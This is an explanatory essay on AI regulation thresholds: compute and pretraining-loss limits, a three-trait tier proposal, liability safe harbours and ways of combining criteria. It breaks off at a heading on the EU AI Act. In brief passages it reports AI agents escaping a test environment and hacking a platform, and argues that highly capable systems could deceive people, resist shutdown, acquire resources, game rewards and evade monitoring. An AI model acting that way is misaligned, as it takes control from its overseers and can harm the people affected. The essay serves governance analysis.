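# Regulating AI by combinations of capabilities rather than by any single threshold

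## Single thresholds in AI rules and what they miss

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence use a single threshold, meaning they apply once one measured quantity passes a set value. That quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A combination rule applies only when a system meets several conditions together. One version would put the strictest limits on AI systems that combine autonomy, broad abilities and high skill, and lighter limits on systems with only two of those traits. The case for such a rule depends a good deal on how badly single thresholds perform, and by December 2026 AI developers had published some of the best evidence on that.

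### Thresholds and proxies

A regulatory threshold is a line on a scale, with one set of duties below it and a heavier set above. Ideally the scale would measure the danger itself, but regulators often cannot measure that, or cannot do so in time, so they use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the danger. For example, drunk drivers are dangerous because they are impaired, but police have no good way to measure impairment at the roadside, so the law limits blood alcohol, which they can test. Some drivers are unsafe below the limit and a few are probably safe above it. Legislatures accept those errors in exchange for a rule that everybody can check.

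With AI, the danger lies in what a model can do, and developers find that out by testing the model after they have trained it, sometimes long after. Training compute is available sooner. A developer planning a training run can estimate it by multiplying four numbers:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

A cluster of 25,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, performs 10^19 operations a second in total. It reaches 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. An outsider who knows the size of the data centre and the length of the run can do the same calculation, so a developer would struggle to hide a very large run. There was also reason to think that compute tracked the danger, because for years developers got much of their improvement by training larger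 models on more text, which both require more compute.

The two most important compute thresholds in late 2026 are the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute) and California SB 53's 10^26. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that New York also uses 10^26. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test, according to the National Law Review. Legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition, partly by excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

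Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a trade-off for lawmakers: if they define the regulated category too broadly, fairly harmless models carry needless burdens, and if they define it too narrowly, dangerous models escape regulation. A regulator can manage this trade-off by raising or lowering the threshold, provided it is based on a good proxy for danger. With a poor proxy, harmless and dangerous models are mixed together along the scale, so no threshold can separate them.

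### Capable models below the compute line

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. The fullest account of his statement is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

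The figure apparently includes the stages after a model's first training on text. McCandlish clarified that it does, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers now spend a large share of their effort on these later stages, so a count that left them out would understate what went into training the models.

In reply to the post, the forum member Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, which requires a company to have trained only one model above that threshold. The larger gap in the law is that a company with equally efficient methods but no model above the threshold could match the abilities of Anthropic's mid-sized models without ever meeting the definition.

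Nesov also guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that the training methods that arrived later in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could use those methods to build an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. Another improvement of the same size would put that model well below the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but it is hard to dispute that as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

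Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for the models of large developers. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to burden itself. Still, the lower threshold would help only temporarily. If methods improve threefold at each step, as in Nesov's guess, two steps would offset nearly all of a tenfold cut. A threshold of 10^25 also covers older, less efficient models whose abilities newer ones have long surpassed. McCandlish did not present the cut as sufficient, and argued that regulators should look beyond the size of a single training run to what a model can do and how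 fast AI is accelerating research.

McCandlish's weakest piece of evidence is an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and hacked the platform. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state gave a different reason for not applying SB 53, which was that the hack fell short of the law's reporting threshold. That threshold may well concern the harm an incident does, in which case a lower compute threshold would not have brought the hack under the law.

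### A limit on pretraining loss

If compute misses improvements in algorithms, an obvious fix is to measure the trained model rather than the inputs to training. On November 22, 2026, two weeks before McCandlish's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as the measure.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each point in a passage. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the true next piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely candidates. A developer that finds a better algorithm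 can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so loss reflects improvements that a count of operations leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this argument for loss by a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Pachocki asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross each limit until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools to monitor it. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan also included common ways for developers to test models and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

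Along with the essay, OpenAI published its own scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's code kept out of training. On a logarithmic scale, the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Most of the drop is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

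OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a post on November 30. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each limit. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

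Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he raised three objections to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss is blind to reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, developers reward a model for good results, and so teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. None of that changes the loss of the underlying pretrained model. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better. The figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives them, are these:

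| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 and o3 are stronger evidence against a loss threshold, because the model with the lower loss has the lower score. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which amounts to more than a year of progress at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but it scores 12 points lower. A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is much more capable.

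The index is Anthropic's own, and the company has said that it prefers tests of capability to loss, so a sceptic might want other evidence. Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's curve the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though anyone who used both models would see that AI had improved.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by reorganising training or reformatting the test. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high. It could remove code from the pretraining text and teach the model to program later, by reinforcement learning, and a test on code would then understate the released model's ability. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes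 Claude's Loss Curve*. A common limit would therefore need a shared test. That looks like a solvable problem, and Mowshowitz thinks that even figures comparable only within one company's models would be worth having at first.

The last of the three objections is that limits on pretraining would give developers an incentive to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because a model that learns from rewards can learn ways of earning them that its developers never intended. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) infers from Kaplan's reply that developers could also use a pause at the limit to find better training methods, so the pause might end with a larger jump past it.

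These objections are strong against using loss as the only measure. They are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, since he asked for "other measurements" from the start, as Kaplan's summary acknowledges. According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative is also a set of measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the two companies agree that one number is not enough, but they have not settled which measures to combine, or whether a limit should apply when a model passes the threshold on any one of them or only when it passes all of them.

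### Three traits in place of one scale

Compute and loss both place every model on one scale of general strength. A regulator might find it more useful to know what kind of strength a system has, and the rule discussed here distinguishes three kinds. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or real-world actions without significant human involvement. Breadth, which many sources call generality, is the range of different tasks a system can do or learn. Skill, which some sources call intelligence, is how well a system does its tasks compared with human experts. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist has a great deal of skill, almost no breadth and essentially no autonomy. Few people would want to regulate it like an agent that can run a company's computer network unsupervised. A rule might instead restrict systems that have all three traits and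 permit those that have no more than two.

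## The proposal to restrict systems that are autonomous, broad and highly skilled at once

Two documents from early 2025 propose such a rule. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) in February. In March, Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the institute but wrote in his own name, proposed nearly the same rule in a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human*, and added a liability scheme. The essay grew out of Aguirre (2024), *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, which started from hard limits on computation.

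Both documents call the three traits autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the initials spell AGI. Those letters usually stand for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, had already proposed separate levels of performance, generality and autonomy for comparing models and assessing their risks. The 2025 documents attach legal duties to such levels.

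### Why all three traits together

The Future of Life Institute argues that a machine combining autonomy, breadth and high skill could replace a person entirely, because only humans now combine all three. The institute quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes all three traits. An employer whose system lacks one of them still needs a person to catch its mistakes if it is unskilled, to do most of the job if it is narrow, or to give it instructions if it is not autonomous.

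The institute also argues that a system with all three traits could escape human control. It could deceive people, make long-term plans and act on them. Its goals would by default include staying switched on and acquiring resources, and the usual reasoning is that both help with almost any other goal. Escape is much harder for a system that lacks one of the traits. A self-driving car, for example, can cause a fatal crash but cannot rent a server or mislead an auditor.

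Aguirre also describes a way of losing control that requires no misbehaviour by the machine. If a system keeps giving good advice, the people in charge will approve more and more of it without understanding it, and competition will push them to delegate faster. He compares them to a chief executive whose entire staff works at 100 times the executive's speed. This argument is more convincing than the one about escape, since it holds even if the system does exactly what its owner wants. But it also counts against the rule, because a passive adviser with enough breadth and skill could take over decisions in much the same way, and the rule would treat it as having only two of the three traits.

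Aguirre does not claim that systems are safe if they lack at least one of the three traits. In "Engineering the future," a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he calls such systems "Tool AI" and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He also admits that cures for many diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI. He thinks the delay is worth it because people can still build AGI later, once they can do it safely.

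### What counts as "strong"

The Future of Life Institute considers a system strong in autonomy if, without much supervision or help from people, it can "perform many-step tasks and/or take complex real-world actions". Autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots meet this definition, but image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, do not.

Strong breadth means "a wide scope of application", success at tasks "for which the model was not deliberately and specifically trained", and a "significant ability to learn new tasks". The institute's examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games. It excludes autonomous vehicles, image generators and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

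Strong skill means "matching human expert-level performance on the tasks for which the model performs best". A general model must do this "across a broad range of tasks". AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have strong skill by this definition, while GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

Because the definition of autonomy uses "and/or", MuZero counts as autonomous if the definition is read literally, since a game of Go is a many-step task and MuZero plays it with no human help. MuZero would then be strong in all three traits, alongside the most dangerous systems, although hardly anybody would consider a game-playing program a threat. The institute surely did not intend this, since it lists MuZero only under breadth and skill. Changing "and/or" to "and" would fix the problem, but it would also exempt a system that could do months of research on its own without taking any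 action in the physical world.

Aguirre copies these definitions with one change. He also counts a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks. A language model alone only answers prompts, but a programmer can turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it repeatedly. Under the institute's wording, a developer could release the bare model and call it passive. Aguirre's wording largely prevents that, though a regulator would still have to decide what counts as easy, and for whom. A modification that takes a large company an afternoon might be beyond most individual users.

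### The five risk tiers

A system's tier is the number of traits in which it is strong, except that tier 4 depends on compute. These are the requirements in the Future of Life Institute version:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in no trait | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail |
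| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Official approval of a company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

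The rule permits systems with two of the three traits, under conditions. A developer has to register before training one. Before release, it has to persuade the authorities of every country where people can use the system that the chance of major harm is low enough. Aguirre also asks for independent audits. He calls the developer's submission a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a stated level.

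The institute likens tier 2 to nuclear power. It says US authorities allow a plant only after approving a study that puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Neither document gives the equivalent number for AI or defines major harm. For systems with two of the three traits, the requirement could be a formality or close to a ban, depending on that number.

The duties before training are also hard to apply, because developers would have to forecast a model's tier before they could test it. A tier 2 system needs only registration, while a tier 3 system has to wait for approval. If a model forecast to be tier 2 turned out to be tier 3, its developer would already have trained it without the required approval.

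The documents differ most in what they require before a tier 3 system is deployed. The institute requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre accepts a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, though he adds alignment with human values to the specifications. He also favours formal proofs, but wrote in 2025 that people could produce them only for quite short programs and simple properties.

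The institute answered that AI would soon write both the proofs and new programs suited to proof, which developers could deploy in place of neural networks that nobody can verify. Even so, somebody has to define mathematically what it means for a system that can influence people as well as software to resist being turned off. Until then, the institute's tier 3 amounts to a ban, whereas a regulator applying Aguirre's version could accept strong evidence short of proof. Aguirre is also more lenient in tier 1, where he would require a safety case only for some systems, depending on their risk and use.

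### Classifying five systems

AlphaFold is better at its task than any human, but it cannot do other tasks and does not act on its own. The Future of Life Institute therefore puts AlphaFold in tier 1, as a system that is strong in only one of the three traits.

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, is also in tier 1. It was broad because it could answer questions, write text and help with simple code. But it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly, so it was not highly skilled, and it did not act on its own.

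The institute puts o3 in tier 2. The model is as broad as GPT-3, and it is strong in skill because it can answer science questions at doctoral level, so the institute evidently did not consider it autonomous. That judgment is doubtful under Aguirre's wording. He observed in his 2024 essay that programmers can turn language models into agents by wrapping other software around them. If that is easy to do with o3, the model has all three traits and belongs in tier 3. Aguirre names o3 only as an example of skill.

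A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, so its tier depends on how well it drives. If it drives worse than an expert human, it has one strong trait and needs only an audit. If it matches an expert, it has two, and the developer must register and get a risk assessment approved. The rule gets stricter as the car gets safer, which is backwards when the main danger is bad driving. Governments already regulate cars heavily, so the practical harm may be small. But the same problem would arise with surgical robots and other narrow machines.

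The last case is a current AI agent, a general model with tools for editing files, running programs and using websites. *The CASX Framework* (Smith and Leiss, 2026) reports that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solves more than 80% of complex software bugs without oversight. Fixing such a bug takes many steps, so the agent is autonomous. Its model handles many subjects besides code, so the agent is also broad. The model is newer and stronger than o3, which the institute already counted as expert, so the agent is highly skilled too. These three traits put it in tier 3.

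A developer could reply that its agent is still worse than experts at some tasks, and the definition does not specify how many tasks make a "broad range". But such agents are no longer unusual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI agents in general as "increasingly autonomous, capable, and widely applicable", which matches the three traits.

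In early 2025, the institute's proposed limits applied mostly to systems that developers had not built yet. A government that adopted the same text at the end of 2026 would have to decide what to do with agents that many people already use. The institute has not adjusted the proposal to account for them. Its web page still had the same tiers and definitions in July 2026, with o3 among the examples, and the Keep the Future Human campaign was promoting the same measures in August.

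### Liability and safe harbours

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, as the EU AI Act did, so he wants legislators to start with liability. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, and a new law could clarify that liability for the riskiest systems without setting detailed technical standards. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that the law treat a system with all three traits as abnormally dangerous by default. Courts and regulators already treat the transport of explosives, poisons and radioactive waste this way.

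The developer would then face strict liability, so it would have to pay for harm its system causes even if nobody can show the developer was at fault. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the cost. If one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it, a third hosts the agent, and the agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital would not have to prove which company made the mistake. That seems fair when even the makers do not fully understand how the system works.

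End users would not face this liability. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. Aguirre hopes these measures will lead companies to choose not to build AGI until they can make it controllable.

A developer can return to ordinary, fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. Aguirre offers one for each of these kinds of system:

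- "weak" systems, which are roughly below human expert level at the tasks for which their developers intend them
- "narrow" systems, which have a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that developers specifically designed and trained them to do
- "passive" systems, which "even under modest modification" have very little ability to act or do complex many-step tasks without direct human involvement
- small systems, which stay at least ten times below the compute caps in both training and operation
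- systems whose developers can prove them safe, or can show that the expected harm is negligible.

In most cases the developer must make its argument in a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor credentialed by the agency must approve. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best. Aguirre's examples of systems that would qualify include a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car, and a highly capable general system that cannot do much without a person. Once regulation exists, complying with it would become the safe harbour.

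The safe harbour for small systems looks like a mistake. Its training limit is a tenth of the cap, or 10^26 FLOP, and McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. A developer needs only credible estimates of its compute to qualify. If Anthropic also ran those models below the operating limit, it could avoid strict liability for agents with all three traits by reporting two numbers. This would bring back the single threshold and its main weakness.

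Aguirre's plan has two partial defences. He says the threshold should be *at least* ten times below the caps, so a legislature could set it much lower. He also counts compute more broadly than most laws do. For instance, if a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the small model's total includes the compute that went into the larger one.

The definition of "weak" has a smaller flaw. It refers to the tasks a developer intends a system to do, while the definition of strong skill refers to the tasks the system does best. A model sold for customer service that was mediocre at that job but expert at chemistry would count as strong for the tiers and weak for the safe harbour. Legislators could fix this by using one definition for both.

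### Compute caps behind the rule

Aguirre thinks the combination rule is insufficient on its own. He separates what governments must prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence (AI that outperforms even whole human institutions), from what they only need to manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition that inspectors can check, and the three traits do not provide one because people will keep disagreeing about whether a given system is AGI. He therefore adds the two caps, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second in operation, which apply however anyone judges a system's traits.

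The caps are not enough by themselves either. Aguirre writes that unless governments set them very low, they would probably still allow AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He wants the trait rule to deal with systems below the caps and the caps to stop anything much larger.

Enforcement would rely on hardware. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and the chips can carry security features that let an outside party monitor and limit their use. Developers would report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. A connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

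The proposed speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second is too loose to keep people in charge of a model the size of GPT-4. In a 2024 essay, Aguirre estimates that such a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text at human speed. At the cap, it could work 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast, or run as that many copies at human speed. Aguirre wants a speed limit partly because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that runs dramatically faster than they do, but his cap would allow such a system. The cap may still help to prevent superintelligence.

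Like every compute threshold, the training cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. In 2025 Aguirre cited a finding that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he conceded that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the same held for the most capable AI. At that rate, a model that needed 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 would need only about 2 × 10^26 in December 2026. If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 is roughly right, one of the strongest models of 2026 was well below the cap. Under Aguirre's plan an international agency could lower the caps to compensate, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as algorithms improved.

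The two documents also word tier 4 differently. The Future of Life Institute would prohibit any system above the caps, including a narrow weather model if it used enough compute. Aguirre's table would prohibit a model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only systems that have all three traits and exceed a cap. Elsewhere he applies the caps to all AI models, so the broader reading is probably right.

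### Rival schemes

Several researchers have proposed other traits or other ways of weighing them. Smith and Leiss use capability, autonomy, scale and access, which they call CASX. Scale covers compute and the number of users and running copies. Access is a system's connection to infrastructure, financial systems or physical machinery. The companion site to their book, *What Should Governments Do?*, calls intelligence a poor trigger for regulation and recommends properties that regulators can observe. Duties would apply automatically once the factors passed set levels. This is modelled on the EU's Seveso III directive, which bases an operator's duties on the quantity of hazardous substances at its site, regardless of its past record.

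Access is an improvement on the three traits. An agent that controls a power grid can do far more damage than the same agent on an isolated test machine, but the institute's rule puts both in the same tier. The rejection of intelligence is less convincing. Smith and Leiss define capability as solving novel problems across diverse domains without specific training, which combines breadth and skill in one factor that a regulator would still have to test for.

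*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also uses four properties (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), but to distinguish kinds of agent so that regulators can fit rules to each kind. This approach is more precise than counting how many properties a system has to a high degree, but it is harder to write into law.

The institute's count gives every trait the same weight, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives autonomy more, on the grounds that it multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. Its autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. The top two levels push a system towards the model's Tier 3 even if capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Systems for dangerous fields such as biological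 design also move up, and Aguirre suggests a similar exception for expert virology systems in a footnote.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) uses autonomy as its main test. The policy brief by interface does something similar for liability, with five levels of autonomy. Users bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers bear more as the agent acts more independently. This gradual shift avoids the sudden jump in Aguirre's scheme, where a small disagreement about one trait can decide whether a company faces strict liability. But a scale of autonomy alone does not account for how many different things an agent can do.

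An older objection to steering developers towards passive tools comes from Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete such tools. An agent can choose what data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which outside software to use, so it becomes both more capable and more commercially useful than a passive tool. Aguirre partly concedes this when he notes that pushing one trait hard tends to raise the others. Companies have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a sharp increase in the deployment of agents in 2025. But those companies did not face the strict liability that Aguirre proposes, which might have made passive tools more profitable than agents.

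## Ways of joining several conditions into one rule

In the Future of Life Institute's tiers, a system moves up one tier for each trait in which it is strong. Lawmakers could combine the same three traits into a rule in several other ways, so two legislatures that agreed on the traits and on how to score them could still regulate very different systems.

Suppose an agency scores every system from 0 to 10 for autonomy, breadth and skill, and treats 7 as strong. System A scores 7 on all three. System B scores 6 for autonomy and 10 for breadth and skill, so it needs slightly more human involvement than A but is broader and more skilled. System C also scores 10 for breadth and skill, but only 1 for autonomy because it does little except answer questions. B is probably the most dangerous of the three. If passive systems are fairly safe, a good rule would restrict A and B and permit C.

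With whole-number scores there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible combinations, so it is also possible to count how many of them each rule would catch:

| Rule | Catches A? | Catches B? | Catches C? | Combinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 on every trait (AND) | Yes | No | No | 64 |
| Product of at least 343 | Yes (343) | Yes (600) | No (100) | 145 |
| Sum of at least 21 | Yes (21) | Yes (26) | Yes (21) | 220 |
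| At least 7 on two or more traits (count) | Yes (3) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | 400 |
| At least 7 on any trait (OR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 988 |

The last column shows how many of these combinations a rule covers, not how many products it would affect, because real systems are not spread evenly over the combinations.

Except for the count, each of these rules requires some kind of average of the three scores to reach 7. The AND rule uses the lowest score, the product rule uses the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), the sum rule uses the ordinary average, and the OR rule uses the highest score. The geometric mean is never below the lowest score or above the ordinary average, so the product rule catches everything the AND rule does, the sum rule catches everything the product rule does, and the OR rule catches the most.

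### All of the conditions, or any of them

An AND rule suits lawmakers who want to restrict very few systems. It also needs only simple measurements, because the agency just has to decide whether each score is above or below the threshold. But a high score on one trait cannot make up for a low score on another. B is not covered because it is one point short on autonomy, although it scores three points higher than A on both breadth and skill.

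A designer could lower the line to 6, which would catch B. But that would also catch a system scoring (6, 6, 6), which is weaker than A in every respect, and would nearly double the number of combinations caught, from 64 to 125. A better fix is to add a second way to meet the rule: at least 7 on every trait, *or* at least 5 on one trait and 9 on the other two. This version catches A and B, permits C, and needs no arithmetic. But somebody must now define three levels of each trait instead of one, and some results near the lines are still odd. For example, the rule would catch (5, 9, 9) and permit (4, 10, 10).

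An AND rule can include a threshold that moves over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as systems that are both general-purpose and no more than a year behind the state of the art in performance. The performance threshold rises as the state of the art advances, without new legislation. Older models stop being covered as they fall behind, whether or not they have become safer.

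An OR rule applies as soon as a system meets one condition. Here it covers all three systems, along with every chess program and protein model that is excellent at one thing, so it loses the main advantage of a combination rule. It makes more sense when meeting any one condition is alarming by itself, or when the duties are light. An OR rule that exempted chess programs would need a very high threshold for each condition.

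*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is a worked example of an OR rule. The model assigns a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes (capability, autonomy, the domain of use, and declared purpose and safety), and the system's overall tier is the highest of the four:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage and safety)

A system offered for classroom use still belongs in tier 3 if its autonomy puts it there, so a company cannot easily get lighter treatment by relabelling a product. C would probably be in the top tier too because of its capability, even though it is passive.

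Measurement errors also tend to make an AND rule too lenient and an OR rule too strict. Suppose a rule covers three traits, the test for each trait is right nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent. A system that is strong in all three traits passes all three tests 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so an AND rule misses it 27% of the time. A system that is strong in none of them sets off an OR rule by mistake 27% of the time.

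### Counting and adding

A rule can also count traits. If there are three, requiring all of them is the same as AND, requiring any one is the same as OR, and requiring two falls between them. The institute's tiers attach different duties to each number of traits, which is more flexible than a single cut-off. Some firearms laws have also counted features, covering weapons that had at least two.

A count ignores how far a system is above or below each threshold. B and C both have two strong traits, so the institute would put them in the same tier, though B is nearly as autonomous as A and C is almost entirely passive. A designer could turn the count into a sum by giving partial credit, say one point for a moderate level of a trait and two for a strong one.

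A rule that adds the scores lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in another, so it covers B. But it also covers C, which has 20 points for breadth and skill and needs only one for autonomy to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold does not help, because A and C both score exactly 21, and any threshold that exempts C also exempts A.

Weights can separate them. If autonomy counts double, A scores 28, B scores 32 and C scores 22, and a threshold of 28 gives the result the designer wanted. Any autonomy weight above 1 would put A ahead of C. But a system scoring (10, 7, 1) also reaches 28, although it does nearly everything badly. It could cause accidents, but it hardly belongs in the same class as A.

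Giving autonomy a weight of 2 also implies that one more point of autonomy is always exactly as dangerous as two more points of skill. Nobody has evidence for this, and companies would have good reason to lobby over the number.

### Multiplying

The product rule classifies all three systems correctly without weights. A low score on one trait lowers the whole product, so C's perfect scores for breadth and skill are not enough to reach the threshold. A system with 10 for both would also need an autonomy score of at least 3.43.

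However, multiplying scores requires much stronger assumptions about what they measure than an AND rule does. Raising a system's autonomy score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 5 to 10, so the rule treats the two changes as equally important. That is reasonable only if a score of 10 represents twice as much autonomy as a score of 5, and a score of 0 represents none.

Suppose a second agency also ranks A as the most autonomous of the three systems and C as the least, but scores C's autonomy at 4 instead of 1. C's product rises from 100 to 400, so the product rule now covers it. The AND rule would give the same results as before, because C's autonomy score is still below 7.

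Moving a scale's zero point can also change how a product ranks systems. If the agency added 5 to every autonomy score, A's product would be 12 × 7 × 7 = 588 and C's would be 6 × 10 × 10 = 600, so C would now rank above A. Scoring autonomy out of 100 would make every product ten times larger, which the agency could offset by multiplying the threshold by ten. With sums, adding 5 to every autonomy score changes nothing if the threshold also rises by 5, but scoring autonomy out of 100 gives it ten times the weight.

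Missile controls can trade off range against payload because engineers measure them in kilometres and kilograms. AI traits mostly lack such units. MAIAM, for instance, describes its autonomy scale as ordinal, which means that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 4 is not "twice" level 2, so MAIAM's formula sensibly takes a maximum instead of multiplying.

A regulator could look for a better unit, such as hours of unsupervised work for autonomy, where zero means none and ten is twice five. But twice the hours may not mean twice the danger, and breadth has no comparable unit. For now, an AND rule with a second route, like the one described above, seems better than a product because it gives the same results for A, B and C and only requires an agency to rank systems.

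### Factors for an official to weigh: the EU AI Act

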